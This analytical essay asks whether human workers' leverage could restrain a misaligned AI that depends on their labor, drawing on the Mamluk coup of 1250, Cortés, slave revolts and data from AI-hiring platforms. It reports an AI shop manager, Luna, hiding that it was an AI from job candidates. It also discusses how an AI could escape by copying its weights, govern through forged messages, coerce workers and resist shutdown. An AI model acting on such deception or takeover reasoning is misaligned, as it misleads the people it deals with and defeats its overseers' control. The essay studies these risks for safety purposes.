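# Disanalogies between historical subordinate labor and humans working for a dependent AI

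## What does history suggest about an AI that needs human workers?

Subordinate labor is work that people do under the command of a ruler or master, whether as slaves, as serfs or for a wage. Rulers have always needed it, and the people who supplied it sometimes used that need to take power. In 1250, for example, the Mamluks, who were slave soldiers, killed the sultan of Egypt and took his throne. More often, workers won smaller concessions, such as better pay or the right to leave.

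AI systems need human labor too. People run the power plants, repair the cooling systems and make the chips. Writers on AI safety have therefore begun to ask whether workers could restrain a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what the people around it want) the way subordinates have sometimes restrained rulers. The argument that they could has four steps.

1. A misaligned AI would at first be a dependent AI, one that cannot keep its hardware, power supply and repairs going without human labor.
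2. People whose labor a ruler needs can withhold it.
3. In the past, people in that position have limited rulers and sometimes overthrown them.
4. So human workers could limit a misaligned AI for as long as it needs them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for today's systems. The problem is that the word "people" changes meaning from one premise to the next. The people who withhold labor are always a particular group, such as the operators of one power station, and an AI that needs humankind may not need that group. The third premise is true, but it leaves open how often such people succeeded and what advantages they had when they did.

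### Dependence as a source of power

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic account of why being needed confers power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). His rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B here means the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

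Suppose a dairy has one refrigeration mechanic and needs ten days to find and train another. When the cooling plant stops, $2,000 worth of milk spoils each day, so the mechanic can cost the dairy $20,000 by walking out during a breakdown. That sum is her leverage, meaning what one party can make another lose by withholding cooperation. The ten days are the replacement time, or how long it takes to restore the work after the people who did it stop. If a second mechanic in a nearby town could start the next day, the first mechanic's leverage would drop to $2,000, even though her skill and the rate of spoilage hadn't changed.

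A ruler can need people desperately and still dominate them, because Emerson's rule applies in both directions at once. This is why slavery could last. A sugar planter in the Caribbean depended on enslaved workers for the entire crop, which gave them real power over him. But they depended on him for food, and he could flog or kill them, so he had even more power over them.

Emerson also described four ways a disadvantaged party can improve its position. It can learn to care less about what the other side offers, or find another source, as an AI would by building robots. It can also make itself more valuable to the other side, or join with others, as workers do in a union, so that the other side has no alternative.

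### What a dependent AI needs people for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that the AI would then soon stop running too. Data centers draw on a grid that people operate and repair, using parts that people make. The processors that do most AI computing last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains anyone has built, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the know-how belongs to engineers who learned it by apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. Steps like these are chokepoints, meaning tasks that the rest of the system needs and that only a few people can do.

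Workers in these jobs have different kinds of leverage. If the operators of a local grid walk out and the power fails, a data center can run on its backup generators for hours or perhaps days. A walkout by chip engineers would stop the AI from growing, but the AI would keep running because its existing chips would last for years, with occasional failures. A strike by some of the workers who are hardest to replace would therefore take the longest to harm the AI.

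An AI population needs far more labor to grow than to maintain itself. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, described the work that growth requires in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. The population could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same machines. After that, people or machines would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power sources.

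Military force also depends on human workers. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, notes that someone has to switch on a small military drone before it flies, and that a crew has to load a larger one onto its catapult. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Robots cannot yet replace these workers. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most humanoid robots can do little useful work, and buyers mostly want them for research or marketing.

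An AI might try to enslave or persuade skilled workers until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts argues in a post that it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread across the world, and that this is much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. The AI would also have trouble practicing in secret, since people would notice it teaching itself to make semiconductors. A reader commented that the post overstates these obstacles because it never looks at them as an AI trying to solve them would. The reader has a point, at least about persuasion, because the people who run the grid already turn up for work every morning without anyone having persuaded them of anything about AI. Workers who want to use their leverage need a reason to stop cooperating.

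### How many people, and for how long

The fullest discussion of when AI might stop needing human workers is *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee that *Asterisk* magazine published in 2026. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has covered robotics and self-driving cars for years.

The debate is about what Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that, together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, can keep growing their own population without human thought or labor. If a plague killed all humans, such systems could maintain themselves and the power plants and keep expanding. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

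Lee's main reason is that physical things take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots have a harder job. The human hand is full of touch sensors and moves with great precision, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Even with a good prototype, Lee would expect it to take another ten to twenty years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful. She also considers a stranger possibility, that a very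 capable AI could direct laboratory work leading to tiny self-replicating machines, without going through humanoid robots.

Their disagreement over numbers matters more to the argument from history than the dates do. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. They differ on how far the number could fall before it reaches zero. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people left to handle the remaining tasks. Lee thinks tens of millions would still be closer, though he would not commit to a figure, because the work is spread over so many places. A robot may do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but if the AI needs what the mine produces, somebody has to be there to do the last 1 percent. The same goes for telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere.

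In a world of about eight billion people, an AI that needs 4,000 workers has to find one willing person in two million, while an AI that needs 40 million has to find one in 200 and, on Lee's view, has to find many of them in particular places. Cotra similarly concludes that once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern.

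She also asked Lee about a weaker milestone, at which a thousand people could sustain an AI population by doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he thought it would take far more than a thousand people. He also said he did not think people would put up with it, or at least hoped not. This is the argument from history, but the debate includes no evidence for or against it.

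Skill is much of what makes workers hard to replace, and the earpiece would reduce the need for it. A firm would struggle to replace an engineer with twenty years on one machine, but it could find people to follow spoken instructions almost anywhere. Firms would also have a commercial reason to use earpieces. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes a stage of "AI-directed human labour" in which manual workers wear phones with cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. It estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organizations and two from people moving into manual jobs. If that is even half right, firms would hand out earpieces for profit long before anyone had reason to distrust the system giving the instructions.

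However, an AI can only pass on what it knows, and Lee has a good reply based on this limit. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that developers will have trained AI on such tasks because automating them is profitable, or that AI will be good enough at learning to work them out by trial and error. Whether anyone could do an engineer's job with the earpiece depends on which of them is right, and neither can show that yet.

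In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) also proposes measuring the need for human workers by how much output a sector would lose if every human in it stopped working. In every major sector, that loss has always been 100 percent, because machines such as tractors don't run without people. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. This is close to Emerson's dependence, applied to humankind as a whole. On this scale the need shrinks gradually, so just past adequacy a walkout by everyone would still severely cut production, but the AI could keep some of it going without them.

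Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Cotra's median date for parity in AI production is mid-2032. This milestone covers chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, gives a median of late 2034 for a broader milestone that also includes winning wars. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) discussed findings by her colleagues at METR. They had found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year, and that AI's help with research was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra wrote that, taken naively, this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, but she gave no new date for self-sufficiency.

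How far the news should move that date depends on how long the steps after research take. In the April post, as published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected that once AI had mastered research, production would mainly require installing it in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee argues that installing and building are the slow part. Faster research should therefore shorten Cotra's forecast considerably and Lee's by less.

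Meanwhile, people are coming to need AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. By Emerson's rule, that dependence would increase the AI's power over people even while it still needed their labor.

### The argument on the scale of whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a modern version of the argument from history that has little to do with revolts. It argues that economies and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. States have needed their citizens' work,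 taxes and military service. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper attributes much of the growth of responsive government to that need, since a state that wants educated workers builds schools, and a state that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. The same need constrains autocracies, because they rely on people to carry out orders.

They mean this as a warning. If AI can do the work, unions lose their leverage, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Optimists who trust in workers' leverage and pessimists who fear its loss therefore agree that dependence protected people, and that the protection lasts only as long as workers are needed. If people can foresee the end of that need, this creates a separate bargaining problem.

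This history has two weaknesses as support for the optimist, though. First, the change was slow. Kulveit and colleagues say South Korea and Taiwan took two generations to move from investing in schooling and the rule of law to democracy, while Cotra estimates that AI will depend on people for about ten years. Second, states have treated people terribly while depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that states seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they still relied on human beings for everything they did. Some of these states eventually collapsed, but too late to save the people they had killed.

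### How to test the analogy

An old case and a new one can look alike in many ways that don't affect the outcome. It is useful to find the condition that caused the outcome in the old case, and then check whether that condition holds in the new one.

Livy's account of the first secession of the plebs, in 494 BC, is instructive even if much of it is legend. The common soldiers of Rome, many of them ruined by debt, walked out of the city and camped on a hill a few miles away. They came back when the senate agreed to tribunes, officers who would protect commoners against the magistrates. The walkout worked because Rome needed these particular men and needed them soon. If the senate could have hired another army within a week, the walkout would have failed, even though Rome needed soldiers just as much. If no enemy had been near, the senate could have waited for the camp to run out of food. It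 also helped that the men already belonged to an army, so each could see that the others were leaving too.

A dependent AI needs workers, but that doesn't establish whether it needs any particular workers, how soon their absence would affect it, or whether those workers would know that the others were stopping. A difference between the AI and a historical ruler matters only if it changes something that helped decide the historical case. An AI has no crown or dynasty, which is irrelevant unless one of them helped decide that case. A long list of people ready to take over a striker's job does matter, since the senate came to terms because it couldn't readily replace the strikers.

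Another problem with the evidence is that famous revolts are a selected sample, because historians write about the slaves who won. Haiti is the standard example of a slave revolt that ended slavery and founded a state because there are almost no others. Slavery in the Americas lasted for more than three centuries, even though its plantations could not have brought in a harvest without enslaved workers. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 rulers depended on subordinate labor and 10 of them were overthrown by those workers. Anyone who studies those 10 will find dependence in every case, but the other 190 were dependent too, so dependence cannot be what distinguishes the rulers who fell.

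The records are also skewed in the other direction, because people who worked slowly, broke tools, ran away or quietly got a better ration left far less evidence than people who stormed a palace. A count of successful revolts will therefore overstate how often subordinates overthrew their rulers and miss most of the times they got something from those rulers.

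## Is the AI more like the ruler or the subordinate?

The argument from history treats the AI as the ruler and its human workers as the subordinates, but the roles could also be reversed. People own today's AI systems, train them and can switch them off, so the AI looks more like a slave soldier than a sultan. If so, every case in which subordinates turned their ruler's dependence on them into power is a precedent for the AI rather than for its workers.

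The roles can be assigned in three ways. If the AI is the ruler, it gives the orders at the power stations and chip plants, and the workers who carry them out have the leverage. One would expect the workers to strike, work slowly and bargain, and the AI to grant concessions while it looks for replacements. The historical model is the soldiers who walked out of Rome in 494 BC.

If the AI is the subordinate, people give the orders but have come to need the AI's work, so the AI has the leverage. The precedents are the palace guards, chief ministers and slave regiments that displaced the rulers they worked for. The dangerous time is when rulers badly need a subordinate and threaten to get rid of it anyway.

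If the AI is an outsider, it gets what it needs by recruiting allies among people who are already at odds, and it neither governs nor serves them. Hernán Cortés did this in Mexico, where he landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The people of Tlaxcala, who had fought the Aztecs for generations, first attacked him and then joined him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could easily have killed them but chose to keep fighting the Aztecs. When the capital fell in 1521, the besiegers included tens of thousands of local people and about a thousand Spaniards.

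Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca, then gave the Spaniards food, porters and soldiers. The Huanca recorded these contributions on knotted cords, which they later took to a Spanish court in Lima to claim a reward. Smallpox helped the invaders in both countries.

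In 1520 Cortés was about as dependent on Tlaxcala as he could be, but this didn't help the Aztecs, because the Tlaxcalans had no wish to use their leverage over him on the Aztecs' behalf. An outsider can ignore everyone who refuses to help if enough others agree. This is the main reason it matters whether an AI needs thousands of people or tens of millions. The Tlaxcalans also had a government and an army, so the equivalent ally for an AI would be a company, a ministry or a state, which could supply many workers at once.

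### The Mamluk coup of 1250

Egypt had used slave soldiers before. *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390* (2008), Linda Northrup's chapter in Carl Petry's edited history of Egypt, describes military slavery as a prominent feature of nearly all Islamic societies for a thousand years. Rulers had early warning of the risk. In 861 Turkish guards killed the caliph at Samarra, in what is now Iraq, and over the next nine years they installed and removed four more. Rulers kept buying slave soldiers, so they presumably thought the troops were worth the danger.

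Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, had a particular reason to want slave soldiers. Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr* describes how his army deserted him during an earlier campaign in Syria and a cousin imprisoned him. The few people who stood by him included some of his Mamluks and his concubine Shajar al-Durr, whom he later married. Once he had Egypt, he bought many Turkic slaves, whom traders brought young from the Eurasian steppe. They lost touch with their homes and relied on him for everything, and he had them schooled in Islam and in loyalty to himself. Earlier rulers of his family had balanced different ethnic groups in the army, but al-Salih dropped that precaution and gave his Mamluks the high commands. One of his new regiments was the Bahriyya.

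Sultan al-Salih died in camp in November 1249, while a French crusading army under Louis IX was advancing up the Nile. Shajar al-Durr, the general Fakhr al-Din and the eunuch in charge of the slave regiments kept his death secret. El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, describes a letter they forged in his name, ordering a new oath of loyalty to him, to his son Turanshah and to Fakhr al-Din as commander. Husam al-Din, the free-born officer who governed Cairo, grew suspicious because new decrees reversed the sultan's earlier decisions. He and his friend Ibn Wasil, a historian, eventually traced the signature on one decree to a servant. According to Levanoni, al-Salih had made such deception easier by refusing to see most officials in person, which forced them to deal with him through courtiers.

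Fakhr al-Din died in battle in February 1250. Turanshah arrived that month, and in April his father's army destroyed the French force and captured Louis. The new sultan prepared to free Louis in return for a ransom and the port of Damietta. El-Merheb argues that this deal would have left Turanshah free to purge his father's men. He had already given high offices to followers from his old province, dismissed Husam al-Din, and broken a promise to give Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya. One chronicler reports that Turanshah, when drunk, would slice the tops off candles with his sword and shout that he would do the same to the Bahriyya.

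On May 2, after a banquet, a Mamluk named Baybars struck Turanshah with a sword but only wounded him. Turanshah declared in front of everyone that the Bahriyya had done it, so its men could expect no mercy. They chased him into a wooden tower, threatened to burn it, and killed him when he came down and ran for the river.

Many soldiers in the camp might have saved Turanshah. In the usual account, they were too afraid of the Bahriyya, or set out to help and heard on the way that he was already dead. El-Merheb draws on another chronicle, which mentions twenty-three conspirators and hints that some came from outside the slave regiments. In that version, sergeants of the halqa, a separate elite force, calm their men by saying the attack is for the best. Turanshah calls to Husam al-Din from the tower, but nobody answers. Husam al-Din had cavalry nearby but did nothing. El-Merheb suspects that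 the Mamluks and al-Salih's other officers plotted together, partly because they agreed so quickly on a new government.

Ten years later Baybars himself was sultan, and the regime lasted until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. According to Levanoni (1995), in *A Turning Point in Mamluk History*, the army that had served the ruling elite under the old dynasty now was the elite and supplied the sultans. It also controlled its own recruitment. Sultans bought and trained boys as al-Salih had, so men who had come to Egypt as slaves now chose and trained the next recruits.

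### How well the comparison with AI fits

Writers on AI have jokingly compared a Mamluk's land grant, which lapsed at his death, to a chatbot's memory, which lapses at the end of a conversation. Grants that lapse are a real safeguard because they stop families from building up power, but it is uncertain whether the Mamluks' grants did lapse. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ* (Lev, 2023) cites a chronicler who says that a dead man's grant went to his son, or to a comrade if he had no son.

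In the serious version, a ruler trains perfectly obedient servants, gives them more and more control of the state, and then loses it to them all at once. It's doubtful that such servants were perfectly obedient. Lev points out that most of al-Salih's slave soldiers abandoned him in Syria along with everyone else, and wonders why he still had faith in military slavery. Al-Salih had good evidence that training didn't guarantee loyalty, but he bought more slave soldiers anyway. A developer that saw its models misbehave in tests and kept giving them more responsibility would be in much the same position.

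People at the time also worried about the owner of a slave army at least as much as about the slaves. In 1230, when al-Salih was governing Egypt for his father, he bought several hundred Mamluks, or a thousand by one account. A letter warned his father that al-Salih meant to seize the country, and al-Salih lost his place as heir. AI raises this worry too, because a small group could use AI systems to take power.

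The motive for the coup carries over better. The Bahriyya killed Turanshah because they expected him to get rid of them, and they may not have wanted to rule before that. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) gives two reasons why an AI might seek power over people: to use their labor, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. He thinks an AI with a narrow goal, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, would have little reason to take control of a civilization. The Bahriyya's case suggests that a narrow aim can grow. They wanted to survive one sultan's reign, but once they had murdered him, they could not safely let his relatives have the throne.

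The forged letters may be the closest parallel. Whoever controls what officials read can govern in a ruler's name. An AI that drafted a chief executive's messages and summarized the replies would have a better opportunity than Shajar al-Durr did, since no handwriting would give it away. But the forgers of 1249 were the sultan's wife, his general and his eunuch, and the slave regiment intervened later, by force.

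"The Mamluks" is also a misleading name for whoever took power. Lev describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion, and he doubts Ibn Wasil's claim that it turned the decisive battle against the French. In January 1254 Aybak, a Mamluk who had become sultan, arranged Aqtay's murder, and most of the regiment fled to Damascus. *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society* (Beaumont 2004) quotes an older historian's remark that rival officers killed most of the sultans. The men who took over probably had help from free officers, and their enemies included other Mamluks. An AI takeover that followed this pattern would have people and AI systems on both sides.

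The Mamluks controlled their own recruitment, much as an AI system does when it builds its own successors, but they could not produce recruits and had to import them for more than 250 years. The merchants who brought the boys were paid for them but had no say in how Egypt was run, which is a reason to doubt that an AI's suppliers would control it.

Running the training also didn't keep the system as its founders had made it. Levanoni traces its decline to changes that Sultan al-Nasir Muhammad made in the army between 1310 and 1341. The rule against inheritance didn't hold either. According to Northrup's chapter, descendants of the Bahriyya ruled for most of the fourteenth century, and *The mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2010) treats a seizure of power in 1382 as the return of nondynastic rule. An AI that trained its successors would have to make them turn out as it intended, which its own makers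 had failed to do with it.

The Mamluks were servants who took power, and Cairo prospered under them. They needed Egypt to be habitable and productive for people because they were human beings who needed food and lived on the rents of peasants. A self-sufficient AI would not have this need, so Cairo's prosperity doesn't show that an AI takeover could turn out well.

### Four tests of who rules

Four questions help to settle which role an AI has. The table gives the answers one would expect in each case.

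| Question | AI as ruler | AI as servant | AI as outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands armed force? | The AI | Its owners' government, even if the servant does the fighting | Each ally commands its own |
| Who makes and enforces the law? | The AI | Its owners' government | Nobody does so for both sides |
| Who can leave? | Workers may not be free to go | The owners can replace the servant, which cannot resign | Any ally can go home |
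| Who loses more if cooperation stops? | The workers, unless the AI cannot replace them soon | The servant, until its owners cannot manage without it | The outsider, until it has won |

An AI inside a company today is more like the subordinate. It commands no army or police force. The developer's staff can cut its power, and the state can send officers to seize the machines it runs on. This answer could change completely if AI systems replaced soldiers and officials. An AI also doesn't make law. It cannot own a house or sue anyone, and the company that writes its instructions has to obey statutes and courts.

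The AI cannot resign as its engineers can. Someone could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto another machine, and a capable AI might do this itself, but it would still need someone else's chips and electricity. The Bahriyya had a better way out in 1254, because the ruler of Damascus was Egypt's enemy and let them keep lands they held in Palestine. An escaped AI would be in their position if a rival government offered to host it.

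The AI and the people who work for it are more evenly matched in what each would lose if the work ended. If everyone stopped working for the AI, it would stop running altogether, whereas people managed without it a few years ago. But companies and armies that reorganize around AI can't easily go back, so the AI's position is improving by this measure.

Some AI systems already manage staff, which gives them what Bales calls power-over, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. His example of a harmless case is a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent. The coach can't jail a player who quits, and the club can fire the coach. An AI manager is in the same position if its company can remove it.

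To be the ruler, an AI would need authority that its owners could not simply withdraw, and it would have to go on needing people. Bales shows that both conditions hold only within a narrow range of ability. An AI that is too weak cannot get power over people, while one that can do all the work better than they can has little use for their labor. An AI would want to rule people for their work only between those levels, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone. He adds that the zone may not exist, because any AI able to subdue people might already be able to do without them. The hopeful argument from history therefore works only if the zone exists and lasts long enough for workers to use their leverage.

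### What stood behind a slaveholder

Even in that zone, workers would have an advantage that slaves lacked. A planter didn't have to be stronger than the people he held, because the government used its power to keep them enslaved. In August 1831 Nat Turner and other enslaved people in Southampton County, Virginia, went from farm to farm and killed more than fifty people, starting with the family that held Turner. The revolt collapsed within about two days, because militia came in from the surrounding counties and federal troops followed. People who ran away instead had to get past patrols, and from 1850 a federal law obliged officials in the free states to send them back.

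Suppose an AI secretly ran a company that owned a power station. If the operators walked out, no sheriff would bring them back. They could find other jobs, talk to reporters and ask the government for help. To be in the planter's position, the AI would have to control the government as well as the power station. Bales argues that people attacked by an AI could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some AI systems against others. An AI might therefore find it safer to trade with people than to coerce them.

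The outside world would not automatically take the workers' side, though. If strikers occupied the control room, the police would probably remove them, since the law protects a company's property no matter who controls the company. A court might also order essential staff not to strike. The AI would get this protection without ruling anyone, by acting through an ordinary firm. The protection would last until officials learned that an AI controlled the firm, but a government that relied on the AI for its own defense might hesitate to withdraw it even then.

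### Servant and ruler at the same time

A chief minister serves the king and governs everyone else, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two an AI is. Several people in Egypt around 1250 governed in someone else's name. Al-Salih let Shajar al-Durr govern while he was away on campaign. Custom barred a woman from holding such authority, so he formally gave it to their dead infant son, Khalil, and she signed as Khalil's mother. She kept that signature when the Mamluks made her sultan after Turanshah's murder. Three months later they replaced her with Aybak, whom she had married. When supporters of the old dynasty objected, the Mamluks put one of its children on the throne and governed in his name.

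Historians disagree about whether Shajar al-Durr or Aybak was in charge. According to Levanoni, she held the treasury throughout Aybak's reign, ran the country and kept him out of state affairs. Lev stresses Ibn Wasil's portrayal of her as a political figure with no real power base, who found no one to support her after she had Aybak killed in 1257.

An AI can be both ruler and subordinate, so the four tests work for only one pair of parties at a time. An AI might answer to a board of directors, supervise a thousand technicians and have no authority over the police. The technicians would have leverage over the AI, and the AI would have leverage over the board. A walkout by the technicians could hurt the AI, but the board might be affected first and side with the AI to get the work going again.

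A regent or minister exercises authority on a ruler's behalf, and outsiders can find it hard to tell when that authority has permanently changed hands. For generations, the Frankish kings of the early Middle Ages left government to their chief ministers, the mayors of the palace. In 751 one of these mayors, Pippin, took the crown. According to the royal annals, he had first asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power. Pippin had already governed for years, so the change of title made little practical difference.

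The clearest sign of who rules is whom people obey when the master contradicts the servant. In late 1249 officials obeyed the forged letters because they thought the sultan had sent them. Al-Salih was dead, but if he had been alive, he could have ended the scheme by appearing in person. The following May, Turanshah called to his officers by name from a tower, and they stayed where they were. By the same test, an AI becomes a ruler when people keep following its instructions after its owners have told them to stop. An owner who has approved every one of its recommendations for three years has never tested this, so neither she nor her staff can be sure whom the staff would obey.

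## How fast can an AI recruit and replace workers?

Staff who refuse an AI's orders have leverage only until someone else does their work. An AI with an internet connection could advertise their jobs to millions of people within a minute, but people can sign up for a job long before they can do it. Suppose all the operators of a power station walk out and 10,000 people apply for their jobs that evening. The station will produce no electricity until some of the applicants have passed the background checks and learned the controls.

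The time needed to replace workers after a walkout includes finding candidates, choosing among them, letting them onto the site, training them and checking that they are doing the job properly. The internet has greatly shortened the search for candidates but has shortened the other steps less. In the United States, for example, operating a nuclear reactor's controls unsupervised requires a federal license, and training for the license usually takes more than a year.

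### Sign-ups and finished work on RentAHuman

The best data on AI recruitment come from RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in early February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. Requesters post tasks, which the site calls bounties, and choose among the people who apply. The site also accepts requests directly from software, so an AI agent can post tasks and choose workers without opening a web page. The site holds the payment until the requester approves the work.

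People signed up for RentAHuman very quickly. The site reported 539,000 registered workers in its first two weeks (Mehta and Deshkumar, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) put the number at 776,000 in July, and in December the site's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. These are all the company's own counts. If they are right, growth then slowed sharply, with only about 11,000 workers added between July and December.

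Mehta and Deshkumar collected every listing that was publicly visible on February 20. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing. The median price was $25 per worker. The paper's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. On either figure, there were more than two applications per place. The median listing had 29 applicants, and the most popular had 7,815.

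Much less work got done. Requesters had marked only 37 listings, or 12.2 percent, as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker in any of their places. Requesters had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 percent of all places, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. One author followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing. The completion rate is probably a little too low, since more than half of the listings were still open and the oldest was only two weeks old.

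The site had plenty of applicants, so these numbers don't show that people refuse to work for an AI. It lacked requesters who needed something done and would pay for it. Two posters offered a million dollars as a joke, and an AI that urgently needed a power line repaired would be a more serious employer than they were. But the numbers aren't evidence that such an AI could get the line repaired, because more than nine in ten listings allowed remote work, and many of the jobs, such as following an account or making a phone call, needed almost no training.

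### Who was doing the hiring?

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7 percent, came through programmatic channels, meaning that software sent them to the site directly. A person may still have decided to hire in these cases. Someone who writes a short script to post a listing, or who tells a chatbot to find a person to photograph a shop and then approves the wording, would produce a programmatic listing. The count can also miss AI requesters, because an AI that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. The site's own labels don't help identify AI requesters, since they marked 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including those behind the programmatic listings.

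Some listings showed signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Some requesters told workers to send results to an address that works only on the requester's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." An AI may well have written that, but a person could have told it to.

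Later evidence suggests that people did most of the hiring. YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined 981 listings from May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 676 carried a human label and 72 an agent or bot label, and those 72 came from only 20 display names. The labels come from users or the platform, so they are weak evidence. But according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), Liteplo himself told reporters in October that people who manage or use AI agents usually post the jobs. The article describes one job, posted by a Hungarian artist, that paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours holding a sign that said an AI had hired them.

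Rival sites were nearly empty. YeckehZaare found no jobs on one of them in May and four in August. RentAHuman was still running in December, but its homepage didn't show how many tasks had been completed. *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invests in the company, repeats the founder's claim of 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month.

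An AI that hires strangers at a distance also has to check that they did the work. Among the real tasks in the May sample, 37 percent called for a photograph as proof, 27 percent for a video and 31 percent for something that identified the worker. A photograph can show that someone watered a tree but not that someone tightened a turbine bearing correctly, and a mistake may become clear only when the turbine fails. For skilled work, then, the employer needs a second skilled person or suitable instruments to inspect the result.

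RentAHuman's profile count also overstates how many people an AI could hire through it. A lawyer writing in JURIST signed up from Iran and learned during registration that bounties were not available there. Payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the party to the contract has to be its developer, the account owner or the platform. Any of these can back out. If the site closed an AI's account, the AI could lose touch with all of its recruits at once.

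### Two AI managers and their staff

RentAHuman deals in errands, but the startup Andon Labs has let AI systems hire people for regular jobs. In April 2026 it gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease, along with $100,000, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, a dependent AI in this report's terms, recruited its own workers. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them".

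Luna advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, screened the applications and interviewed people by phone with a synthetic voice. According to TechStory, it rejected physics and computer science students who were curious about working for an AI, because they had no retail experience. It hired two full-time employees. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of the launch post, reports that Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Those candidates had one less reason to turn down the job.

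The same company opened a café in Stockholm that month, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona applied for the permits, designed the menu and found suppliers. Euronews (2026) reports that it also advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, held phone interviews and hired the baristas. Fortune (2026) describes the whole hiring process, from job listing to offer, as autonomous.

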